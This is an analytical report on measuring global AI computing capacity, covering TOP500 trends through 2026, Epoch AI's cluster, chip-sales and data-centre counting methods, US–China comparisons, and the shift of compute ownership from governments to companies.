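Many companies are on the TOP500. The AI-related newcomers in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) include machines from NVIDIA, Microsoft, the cloud companies Nebius and Core42, the telecom companies SoftBank, NTT and Telus, and the translation company DeepL. Samsung and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras also have entries. Few of these companies have explained why they submitted, but most had something to gain.

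Microsoft wanted to rent computers to scientists and engineers as well as to AI developers. When Eagle entered the list in third place in November 2023, ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) said that perhaps the best thing about it was that "you can use it", unlike the machines in national laboratories. Microsoft had already reached tenth place in 2021 with Voyager, which used only 264 servers. Russinovich's *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation* shows Eagle's rank on a timeline of the company's progress. The next step, six months later, is "30x supercomputers", the equivalent of five Eagles a month, so by then Microsoft was measuring its growth in multiples of its own machine. Eagle has since slipped to seventh place with its original score.

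NVIDIA sells complete clusters as well as chips, so its own TOP500 entries also advertise those clusters. Its Eos cluster of H100s entered the list in ninth place on the same day as Eagle. A customer considering the same design can see from the score that it works at that size.

Eni's machines are more like El Capitan than like an AI cluster. HPC7, which ranked sixth in June 2026 with 571.5 petaflop/s, uses the same AMD accelerators as El Capitan. Manufacturers and owners often run HPL when they first test a machine of this type, so submitting the result takes almost no extra work.

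The manufacturer benefits too. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built both of Eni's machines. In its announcement for the November 2025 list, reprinted in MEA Tech Watch's *Three HPE-built exascale systems sweep list of world's fastest* (2025), HPE highlights its six places in the top ten. It also advertises two "sovereign AI factories", clusters meant to give a country its own AI capacity, as the most powerful systems in Canada and in Central Asia. Where there are few large supercomputers, a modest AI cluster can be the most powerful system in the country, which helps the manufacturer sell to governments.

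SoftBank's motive is harder to identify. CHIE-4 was the largest newcomer of November 2025 and entered in 17th place. SoftBank also did the extra work of running HPCG and HPL-MxP on it, which suggests that the company wanted to show the machine's strengths in more than one kind of computing.

Some people in supercomputing don't want more entries from companies. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, leaves out the many machines at cloud and telecom companies because they are "not doing real HPC work" (HPC is high-performance computing). That is reasonable for someone who studies the market for scientific computers, but excluding these machines from the TOP500 would make the list an even worse guide to a country's total computing power.

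### Only 27 new machines

The November 2026 list had 27 new systems (5.4% of the total), which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". A year earlier there had been 45. The ten fastest machines were the same as in June, but the speed needed for 500th place rose by 7.3% in those five months, and the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4%.

According to Открытые системы, the organisers noted a move towards systems that serve many tasks and users instead of setting records, as well as the shift of new hardware to AI. The trade press also mostly connected the low turnover with AI. Shilov (2026) writes in the headline of *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres "soak up new hardware", and Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026) links the unchanged top ten to investment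 moving into AI. ServerNews interprets the same figures as a sign of a mature market and doesn't mention AI as a cause.

The organisers were less certain a year earlier. Strohmaier said then that growth had slowed enormously but that "we don't have proof" of the reason. China's withdrawal explains part of the long decline in new entries, but it probably explains little of the drop from 45 to 27, because China had already almost stopped submitting by 2023.

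AI could reduce the number of new entries in two ways. Companies may be building machines that would once have gone to research centres, and not submitting them to the list. Research centres may also be building fewer machines, or building them later, because AI companies buy the chips first. Lockwood saw signs of the second effect in November 2025. NVIDIA had been shipping its Blackwell chips, including the B200, in large numbers for most of a year, but they were only starting to appear on the list. He found them only in eight-chip servers, not in the 72-chip racks that were filling cloud companies' data centres. Strohmaier suspected that scientists were uneasy about the new chips. Lockwood said instead that scientists could not get them until the cloud companies' orders had been filled.

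The next year's results fit Lockwood's explanation fairly well. The largest newcomer of November 2026, South Korea's HANGANG, still uses chips from the older H100 generation. The number of machines with accelerators rose from 275 to 291, so most of the 27 newcomers probably have them. Their owners would have been competing with AI companies for similar hardware. But a public supercomputer takes years to plan, and HANGANG's owners may have chosen the older chips for their stronger 64-bit arithmetic.

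Morgan blames money more than technology, and thinks supercomputing centres aren't spending enough to keep up with the old rate of growth. This and the AI explanation could both be true, since heavy demand for accelerators makes it harder for a centre on a fixed budget to buy a large machine. The list can't show how much each cause contributed, because it doesn't include prices, delivery dates or the orders that research centres postponed.

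## How are AI clusters counted when their owners do not report them?

Few companies submit their AI clusters to a ranking, so researchers have to find the clusters themselves. They can collect public reports of individual clusters, estimate the number of chips from manufacturers' sales, or inspect data centres in satellite images. Pilz and colleagues relied on public reports for their 2025 dataset. They describe their method in enough detail to follow step by step, except in the case of China.

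### Searching for clusters

The dataset treats each campus as one cluster and sets its threshold at 1% of the leader's speed. This threshold rises over time because each generation of AI models usually takes more computing power to train than the last. For clusters that started up after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100s. The 1% rule required 2,000 in March 2025, so the later database includes smaller clusters than the paper does.

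A program ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day periods. It also searched country by country, with queries like "Albania AI supercomputer". GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then read more than 20,000 web pages and listed every cluster they mentioned, with the number and type of chips. The researchers removed duplicates, which left about 2,500 possible clusters. They used Perplexity, another AI tool, to look for more sources on each one, and checked by hand any that seemed to qualify.

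Researchers also counted machines from other lists, including the TOP500 and MLPerf results. A TOP500 entry usually gives the number of accelerator cores but not the number of chips, so they divided by the number of cores per chip. An H100 counts as 132 cores on that list, so Eagle's 1,900,800 accelerator cores work out to 14,400 chips. They tested this method on machines whose chip counts they already knew.

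Two analysts who read Chinese searched separately for clusters in mainland China and Hong Kong. Pilz and colleagues keep the details secret because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost the relevant information or started serving malware. Epoch AI explains that the public version of the database also hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit. A Chinese cluster of 14,400 chips would appear as 10,000, and one of 15,000 as 20,000. Outsiders can therefore check China's total only roughly.

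The dataset eventually had 825 entries, of which the researchers analyzed 470. They removed 99 entries, most of them too small, along with 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 that were too uncertain and 113 that were still only planned. When an owner enlarges a cluster by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips, the database gets a new entry, and the national totals exclude the old one. Otherwise, a cluster that grew from 100,000 chips to 200,000 would count as 300,000.

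### Filling in power and cost

Owners often publish only some of the details the database records. Amazon, for example, once advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100 chips. In such cases the researchers made an estimate and wrote down their reasoning.

They had reported power figures for only 15% of the systems. For the rest, they used a formula:

power = number of chips × power per chip × 2.03 × building overhead

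The factor of 2.03 accounts for the power used by ordinary processors, network switches and storage. The building overhead factor for cooling and power conversion was 1.10 in 2025. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts, so the formula gives 313 megawatts for the 200,000 chips of Colossus, which the paper rounds to 300. Epoch AI has since lowered the 2.03 to 1.82, which would reduce the estimate to 280 megawatts.

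The power estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the figures that some owners had reported. But the largest clusters use hundreds of times as much power as the smallest, so an estimate could be wrong by a third without lowering the correlation much.

The cost formula multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network, and by 0.85 because large buyers get discounts. Together these come to 1.71, so a $25,000 chip adds about $43,000 to the estimated cost of a cluster. According to Epoch AI, the formula gives $967 million for Frontier. The reported cost was $600 million, or $620 million in 2025 dollars, so the estimate is 56% too high. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. Their national shares depend only on the number of chips and their speed, so errors in power or cost don't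 affect them.

### How many H100s is Frontier worth?

Clusters use many kinds of chips, so a national total needs a common unit. For their country totals, Pilz and colleagues measure each system in H100-equivalents, dividing its highest theoretical speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the 8-bit speed of one H100.

Frontier has 37,632 AMD accelerators, each with a theoretical speed of 383 teraflop/s at 16 bits and no more than that at 8. The conversion is:

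37,632 × 0.383 petaflop/s = 14,413 petaflop/s

14,413 ÷ 1.979 = 7,283 H100-equivalents

An H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so dividing by its 16-bit speed doubles the result to 14,566. The paper uses this second definition in its table of leading machines, so readers who take numbers from different parts of the paper can easily mix the two definitions.

Frontier looks larger still on the 64-bit HPL test. Matching its first score of 1.10 exaflop/s would take about 28,000 H100s running at the per-chip speed that Eagle reached.

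| Basis of comparison | Frontier, in H100s | Colossus, in H100s | Colossus ÷ Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical speed, 8-bit | 7,283 | 200,000 | 27 |
| Theoretical speed, 16-bit | 14,566 | 200,000 | 14 |
| HPL, at Eagle's speed per chip | about 28,000 | 200,000 | 7 |

The 8-bit figure is the best guide to how fast a machine can train a large model now because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. Few developers trained that way in 2022, when Frontier started up, so the 16-bit comparison is fairer for machines of its age. Pilz and colleagues measure growth over time in 16-bit speed because they could not tell when 8-bit training became common.

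The unit also leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI warns that an H100-equivalent from one manufacturer may be more or less useful than one from another, and that the conversion works best for training. But it can mislead even for training. AMD's MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but the chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested it and found it less useful for large-scale training because its software was less mature.

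### The United States and China in March 2025

Pilz and colleagues assigned each cluster to the country where it was located. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total.

| | H100-equivalents | Exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 910 |
| China | 110,000 | 190 |
| European Union | 50,000 | 56 |
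| United States ÷ China | 7.7 | 4.8 |

The paper as first published puts the American total at "almost 9 times" the Chinese one, which matches neither column. Two later summaries don't resolve the discrepancy, since Epoch AI's summary gives the two percentages without a ratio, and the abstract for a workshop at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, gives only the American share. The "almost 9 times" figure may come from a draft with a lower Chinese total. Anyone quoting the study should use 7.7 or 4.8 and name the unit.

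The two ratios differ because of numerical precision. The speeds in exaflop/s appear to be for 16-bit operations, since they match the paper's 16-bit shares, while H100-equivalents use the highest speed available. Converted back into operations per second, the H100-equivalents come to 1.85 times the 16-bit speed for the United States but only 1.15 times for China. American clusters consist largely of H100s, which run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while some of the Chinese machines use chips that gain little or no speed at 8 bits.

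Missing data probably also explains some of the difference. Chinese announcements often omit the chip type or give a speed without stating its precision, so the database may lack an 8-bit speed for a cluster even when its chips have one. In H100-equivalents, the shares would be nearer 80% and 10% than 75% and 15%.

Missing a single cluster can also change the estimated national shares. Colossus had a theoretical 16-bit speed of 198 exaflop/s, more than all the Chinese clusters in the dataset combined. If the search had missed it, the American share would have been about 70%. China's estimated share had reached about 40% at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether the figure was real or only reflected which clusters they had found.

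### What if coverage is uneven?

Several comparisons with outside figures suggest that the dataset held only 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. By March 2025 it included about 1.2 million chips, while public estimates put total production of the same kinds at 10 to 13 million. It included between a fifth and a third of NVIDIA's H100s and H200s, but less than 4% of the TPUs that Google makes for its own data centres. NVIDIA's many customers have reasons to advertise what they buy, whereas Google has little reason to publicise more than a few of its clusters.

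Coverage was better for the most prominent systems. Pilz and colleagues looked up the 25 largest known training runs. For about half, they found a cluster that could have carried out the run, but they had official confirmation for only a third.

The researchers trust the dataset's national shares mainly because of a comparison for China. The market research firm IDC estimated China's total 16-bit capacity at 725 exaflop/s at the end of 2024. The dataset included 146 exaflop/s, or 20% of that total, and it covered between 10% and 14% in each of the four preceding years. The researchers estimated similar coverage for the United States, so they concluded that the dataset was missing a similar share of capacity in both countries.

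The comparison is reassuring but not conclusive. IDC's total includes chips outside large clusters, so the true coverage of Chinese clusters was probably somewhat higher. Pilz and colleagues found no reliable total for the United States, so they judged American coverage from chip production and company holdings. Those methods work badly for China. The dataset had no confirmed clusters of NVIDIA's H20 chips, although NVIDIA had sold about a million of them there, and it included only 3% of the NVIDIA chips attributed to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Overall coverage could still reach 20% because many Chinese entries give a total speed without naming the chips.

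With a range of 10–20%, coverage could be twice as high in one country as in the other. The table shows how this would change the 16-bit shares if coverage of all other countries stayed at 15%.

| Coverage of the United States | Coverage of China | American share | Chinese share | United States ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 16% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 26% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 20% | 84% | 9% | 9.6 |

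The United States leads China in every row, by a ratio that ranges from 2:1 to almost 10:1. China would be ahead only if the dataset's coverage of the United States were at least 4.8 times its coverage of China (for example, 20% against 4%), which IDC's figures make unlikely. The study is therefore good evidence that the United States had far more AI clusters than China in early 2025, but much weaker evidence of how many times more.

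### Counting chips from sales

The chips in an unreported cluster still appear in the accounts of the company that sold them. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a count of chip sales totaling more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The count covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because manufacturers rarely publish exact numbers.

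This total of 15 million H100-equivalents allows a rough check on the cluster dataset, which listed just over a million in March 2025. If the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's capacity, the world had 5 to 10 million at that time, and capacity grew 1.5 to 3 times over the next ten months, which is plausible. But if the dataset covered only 10% of American capacity, the United States alone had 8.5 million, more than half of the world total ten months later. The last row of the table above therefore probably exaggerates the American lead.

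Working out who bought the chips takes more guesswork. NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five largest customers supply about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, then adjusts the results to fit each company's capital spending, which led it to raise Meta's recent share. Suppose the five companies bought 2 million chips in a year, and analysts attribute 30% of them to Microsoft when its true share was 20%. Microsoft would be credited with 600,000 chips instead of 400,000, and the other four together with 200,000 too few. Such errors cancel out in the total for all five, so the total is more reliable than the figure for any one company. Epoch AI estimates that the five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

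Sales figures do not show where a chip is, whether it has been installed, or how many other chips it is connected to. This makes it hard to compare countries, because an American company's chips may be in Malaysia or Norway. Chinese companies may also have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, and sellers would have recorded those chips under their first buyers. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

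According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most leading AI developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. Epoch AI therefore has a separate database, *AI Chip Users*, which estimates how much computing power each large developer uses, whoever owns the hardware.

### Inspecting data centres from above

An AI data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. Its chips produce so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to stand outside, on the roof or along the walls, where it looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation also help distinguish the building from a warehouse.

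Epoch AI finds most sites through announcements and news reports, and some by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found the site by looking for freshly cleared land in satellite images and comparing the new buildings with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

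Epoch AI's model estimates a building's cooling capacity from the number and size of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 megawatts.

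Cooling capacity is somewhat higher than the power the computers draw, because lights and power supplies also produce heat. For companies like Google, Epoch AI normally assumes that the whole facility needs 1.2 times as much power as its computers. The computers in the Omaha building would therefore draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

The next step is to estimate how many chips that power could run:

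number of chips = computer power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

A building that supplies 100 megawatts to its computers can hold about 69,000 H100s, since each needs about 1,450 watts including its share of the other equipment. If the building has NVIDIA's GB200 racks instead, each chip needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit calculations. The building would then hold 48,000 chips, equivalent to 121,000 H100s. Mistaking H100s for GB200s would therefore overstate the building's computing power by about three quarters, even if the power estimate were exact.

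The power estimates seem fairly good. Epoch AI thinks 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Stargate Abilene, an OpenAI site in Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. But some mistakes have been large. The model's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

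The method fails for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Many sites below 100 megawatts go unnoticed, and together they could contain a lot of chips. Permits can fill some of the gaps, since a company normally needs one for its diesel generators, but not every local government publishes them, and building plans change.

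Satellite images also don't show who uses the computers inside. Contracts between AI developers and the companies that rent them chips are often secret.

| Method | Shows best | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports of clusters | Individual clusters and their chips, including older and smaller ones | Clusters that nobody announces, especially those with companies' own chips |
| Chip sales | World totals and the largest owners | Location, installation, networks and most users |
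| Inspection of data centres | Location, power and progress of construction | Small sites, hidden cooling, and often the type of chip |

SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI's method is public, although the Federation notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

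### Epoch AI's databases in late 2026

Epoch AI last updated its cluster database in March 2026. It now labels the database "deprecated" and directs readers to its data centre database, which began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the data centre database covered 86 sites and about 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

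Epoch AI reports that the database now has 99 sites with a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of AI computing power in operation, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. That is at least twice the coverage of the 2025 study, with about a fifth as many entries, because a few very large sites contain much of the world's capacity.

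Most of the sites are still in the United States. Epoch AI includes smaller sites elsewhere for balance, but the share of computing power that the database covers probably still differs a lot between countries. National shares calculated directly from the database would have the same weakness as the 2025 figures of 75% and 15%. The database is more useful for comparing individual sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

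The counts also depend on one another. Epoch AI uses its ownership figures to guess which chips a building contains and, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, uses its analysis of large data centres to help work out who owns which chips. The estimate that the data centre database covers 46% of the world total takes that total from the sales count. If the sales count is too low, the database covers less than 46%. Agreement between two of these counts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate organisations had produced them from separate data.

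## When did companies overtake governments?

Counts of AI clusters usually record who owns each one, so they can show when companies overtook governments. Companies owned more total AI computing power than governments by about 2020, and possibly earlier. They did not own the largest single machine until later, probably late 2023 or the first half of 2024. Companies led in total computing power first because governments spent their money on a few enormous machines, while companies built many smaller ones.

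### The largest machine

Pilz and colleagues list the fastest known AI cluster, by theoretical 16-bit speed, in June of each year from 2019 to 2024 and in March 2025. The table shows each of these clusters at the first date it appears in their list.

| Date | Machine | Owner | 16-bit speed (exaflop/s) | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US Energy Department | 3.46 | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
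| June 2021 | OceanLight | Chinese public centre | 5.95 | 108,000 | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US Energy Department | 14.4 | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24.3 | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 198 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

(A footnote in the same paper gives Summit ten times this speed. The lower figure must be right, because Summit's 27,648 V100 chips could each do 125 teraflop/s.)

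Companies started well behind governments. The machine Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020 had 10,000 V100s, which gave it 36% of Summit's speed. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count OceanLight's processors, which work mainly as ordinary CPUs, as AI chips. Without OceanLight, Summit would probably have led until Frontier started up, so a government would still have been ahead.

Frontier led in June 2023, and Meta was ahead a year later. Microsoft may have taken the lead in November 2023, when its Eagle system entered the TOP500. The 14,400 H100s in Eagle's test run had a theoretical 16-bit speed of 14.2 exaflop/s, about 1% less than Frontier's, but at 8 bits they were twice as fast as Frontier. Microsoft later said these chips were only a fraction of the finished machine.

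Meta's cluster was 69% faster than Frontier with a third fewer chips and about the same electrical power, so its lead came from newer chips. Colossus later had eight times as many chips as Meta's cluster and was eight times as fast. About a quarter of its chips were probably H200s, which have more memory than H100s but the same arithmetic speed.

The Energy Department was still competitive in 2024. Its El Capitan supercomputer was well ahead of Meta's cluster when it entered the TOP500 that November, with a speed of about 44 exaflop/s, or 22% of what Colossus later reached. But xAI had already started up the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in September, with a speed of about 99 exaflop/s.

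From 2019 to March 2025, the leading company machines became 2.7 times faster each year, and the leading public machines 1.9 times faster. If both sectors had the same underlying growth rate, a difference this large would appear by chance about once in 45 times. At these rates, the companies' lead doubles every two years.

### Hidden machines and 64-bit speed

Unannounced machines could move the date in either direction. According to Epoch AI, Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s by August 2024, more than three times as many as Meta's cluster. Less than a fifth of that capacity would have matched Frontier. SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI quotes in its cluster data, put Google's capacity around Omaha and Council Bluffs at more than 500 megawatts in 2023, much of it for TPUs. Google may therefore have passed Frontier before Microsoft or Meta did.

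The same data include a public Chinese machine that probably started up in December 2023, with about 200,000 chips and 80 megawatts of power, twice as much as Frontier. Its entry lists no speed, so Epoch AI cannot include it in its comparisons. The machine could have kept a government in the lead for a few more months, but it is unlikely to have been faster than Colossus, because Colossus's 100,000 H100s needed about twice as much power and were among the most efficient chips available.

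Companies have never led governments in published 64-bit scores. Открытые системы reports that public bodies own the five fastest machines on the November 2026 TOP500. The fastest company machine, Eni's HPC7, has 26% of LineShine's score. Companies trail mostly because those with the largest clusters, such as xAI, don't submit them to the list.

Measuring the unlisted machines by 64-bit speed as well puts the date when companies overtook governments a few months later. At Eagle's speed per chip, Meta's cluster would have scored about 0.96 exaflop/s on HPL, less than Frontier's first score of 1.10. The first 100,000 chips of Colossus would have scored 3.9 exaflop/s, so companies would have moved ahead by September 2024.

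Newer chips could reverse the order again, since even 400,000 GB300s would have a 64-bit peak of only 0.56 exaflop/s, a fifth of LineShine's.

### The largest sites in 2026

Companies have owned every record holder in Epoch AI's data since August 2024. The lead had changed seven times by May 2026, passing between sites owned by Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Meta's Prometheus then had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times as many as El Capitan. The record has doubled about every seven months.

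By November 2026, the largest AI data centre by estimated power capacity was Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that it can supply 1,037 megawatts to its computers. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's new owner, SpaceX, is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third with 824. The estimates are too rough to show for certain which of the top two is larger. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

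### The total

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest is a mixed category of machines with owners from both groups and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

The growth rates give a rough date for when companies overtook public owners. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year and that of public clusters 1.8-fold, so the ratio of private to public power grew 1.5-fold a year. Public owners started with about 1.5 times as much power as companies, so companies caught up in about a year, around the start of 2020. Companies would have passed half of the total a little later, because the total also includes machines with mixed ownership.

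The actual growth was less even, because a single public machine could shift the shares. At the start of 2022, the Chinese machines in the dataset had about 19 exaflop/s, or roughly 40% of a total of about 47 exaflop/s. OceanLight supplied an eighth of that total. Frontier added another 14.4 exaflop/s later that year. If companies had owned 55% of the total just before Frontier started up, their share would have fallen to 42% when it did. Companies may have passed half of the total in 2020, dropped below it again, and stayed above it only from 2022 or 2023.

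Unreported company clusters are a bigger source of error. Governments are usually more open about their machines than companies are. Pilz and colleagues also used about 80% fewer search terms for the years before 2019. They found several unusually large machines from 2017 and 2018, and could not tell whether these were the largest of their time or the dataset was missing others.

If the dataset included all the public sector's computing power in 2019 but only two thirds of the companies', the two sectors were already equal that year. It could easily have missed a third of the companies' computing power, since it included so few of Google's TPUs even in 2025. The estimated date of 2020 is therefore more likely to be too late than too early.

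How mixed ownership is counted could change the date by some months, but it makes little difference to the recent figures. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the companies' share at 80%, the public share at 9% and the mixed share at 11%. Even if every mixed machine counted as public, companies would have four times as much computing power as the public sector.

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range of 69% to 87% for the companies' share. It calculated this range by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 427 clusters it had data for. The range reflects how much the result depends on a few large clusters, but it does not account for companies' tendency to report fewer of their machines.

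Sales figures avoid part of this problem, and they also show ownership becoming more concentrated among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All other companies, including Chinese ones, shared the remaining 29% with every government and university. El Capitan's 44,000 H100-equivalents are about 0.3% of the more than 15 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide.

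### Why companies pulled ahead

Companies overtook governments mainly by spending more. The table compares the two most expensive government machines with Colossus.

| | Frontier | El Capitan | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (exaflop/s) | 14.4 | 44 | 198 |
| Hardware cost | $600 million | $600 million | $7 billion (estimate) |
| Cost per exaflop/s | $42 million | $14 million | $35 million |

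El Capitan cost much less per exaflop/s than Colossus, even though the two started up within months of each other. At El Capitan's rate, the Energy Department could have matched Colossus for about $2.7 billion. National laboratories also seem to get larger discounts than companies. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Oak Ridge paid about half the usual price for Summit's accelerators, and that companies have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as the laboratories.

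The cost of Colossus is uncertain because it comes from a formula that overestimated Frontier's cost by 56%. If the estimate for Colossus is too high by the same percentage, the true cost is $4.5 billion, still more than seven times the cost of El Capitan.

Companies could justify this spending because they expected to earn it back. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for larger clusters, companies used them to train better AI models, and the models attracted users and more investment. Companies also need many clusters to serve those users, whereas a government usually builds a few machines for research.

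In 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure, enough to buy more than 130 machines at El Capitan's price. The planned final version of Colossus 2 would cost about $58 billion, according to Epoch AI (2026). No government laboratory has had a computing budget that large.

Companies can also expand faster than governments. xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in less than six months, while the Energy Department expected Summit and Sierra to arrive about three years after it announced them.

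### Lux and other partnerships

Some governments have responded by building machines with companies. In 2025 Epoch AI's data included several planned clusters with mixed ownership. India's government wanted at least 10,000 accelerators through a public-private partnership. HUMAIN, a state-backed company in Saudi Arabia, planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity within five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 was to build a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI on a campus that the American and Emirati governments had jointly announced.

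Lux, at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory, entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November 2026, with MI355X accelerators from AMD. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). Under the plan the department announced in October 2025, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would house the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

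Lux opened in November 2026 as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for speeding up research with AI. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) lists nuclear fusion and weather prediction among Lux's uses. These are traditional uses of the Department of Energy's machines, but the arrangement differs from the one for Frontier, which is also at Oak Ridge. The department bought Frontier and decides who can use it. With Lux, it gets a new AI machine without paying the full price in advance, but gives up part of the computing time.

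Lux is small compared with the companies' own clusters. Its HPL score must be below that of 12th-ranked HANGANG, 342.6 petaflop/s, which is less than a fifth of El Capitan's. HPL probably understates Lux's value for AI, because AMD designed the MI355X mainly for low-precision arithmetic. Still, the $1 billion for both machines is a seventh of the estimated cost of Colossus. Partnerships of this size give government researchers better equipment, but they won't put the public sector back in the lead.

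### What counts as public?

Lux counts as American in location-based national totals whoever owns it, but its ownership does affect comparisons between sectors. The usual sector categories are based on ownership and funding rather than use. Under the rules of Pilz and colleagues, a company's cluster is private if a government pays 20% of the cost and gets all of the computing time, but mixed if the government pays 30% and gets none.

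In May 2024 Microsoft announced an AI system, cut off from the internet, for American intelligence agencies. Epoch AI lists the Iowa computer behind it as private because Microsoft owns it, although the agencies are its only listed users.

For academic researchers, the cost of access matters more than who owns the machine. They can apply for free time on Frontier, but they usually have to pay to use a company's cluster. Renting 4,000 H100s for a month at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $5.8 million, which few university groups can afford. Academic institutions' share of large-scale AI models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to a study cited by Pilz and colleagues.

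A better measure of public computing power would be the share of computing time that public bodies control. It would count half of a machine that a public laboratory and a company shared equally, and all of a privately owned machine that only government agencies used. But owners rarely publish how they divide the time, and intelligence agencies have good reasons not to.

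## How do governments measure their own AI computing capacity?

Researchers who count AI clusters work from announcements, sales figures and satellite images. A government could order the owners to report what they have, but few governments have tried. In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, wrote that "no country today has sufficient data" on its AI computing capacity. Since then, governments and researchers working with them have counted supercomputers, cloud data centres, chips and operations per second. The results are hard to compare because each count covers different machines.

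### The OECD's three questions

The OECD gave this verdict in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), which it prepared with an expert group co-chaired by people from NVIDIA, the AI company Anthropic and the British government. ("Compute" is the usual word in AI policy for computing capacity.) The co-chairs wanted every country to ask how much AI compute it has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others.

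The blueprint sorts the possible answers under three headings. Capacity is the amount of computing available and in use, now and in the future. Effectiveness depends on whether a country has enough skilled people, and whether researchers and companies can afford to use the machines. Resilience includes security, ownership, supply chains and energy. A country with 50,000 chips and few engineers would do well on capacity but badly on effectiveness.

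The blueprint has no formula for turning the answers into a number. The experts looked for one unit that would cover all AI compute and gave up because hardware and software vary too much. They suggested, among other things, sorting AI systems into classes by performance and counting the systems in each class.

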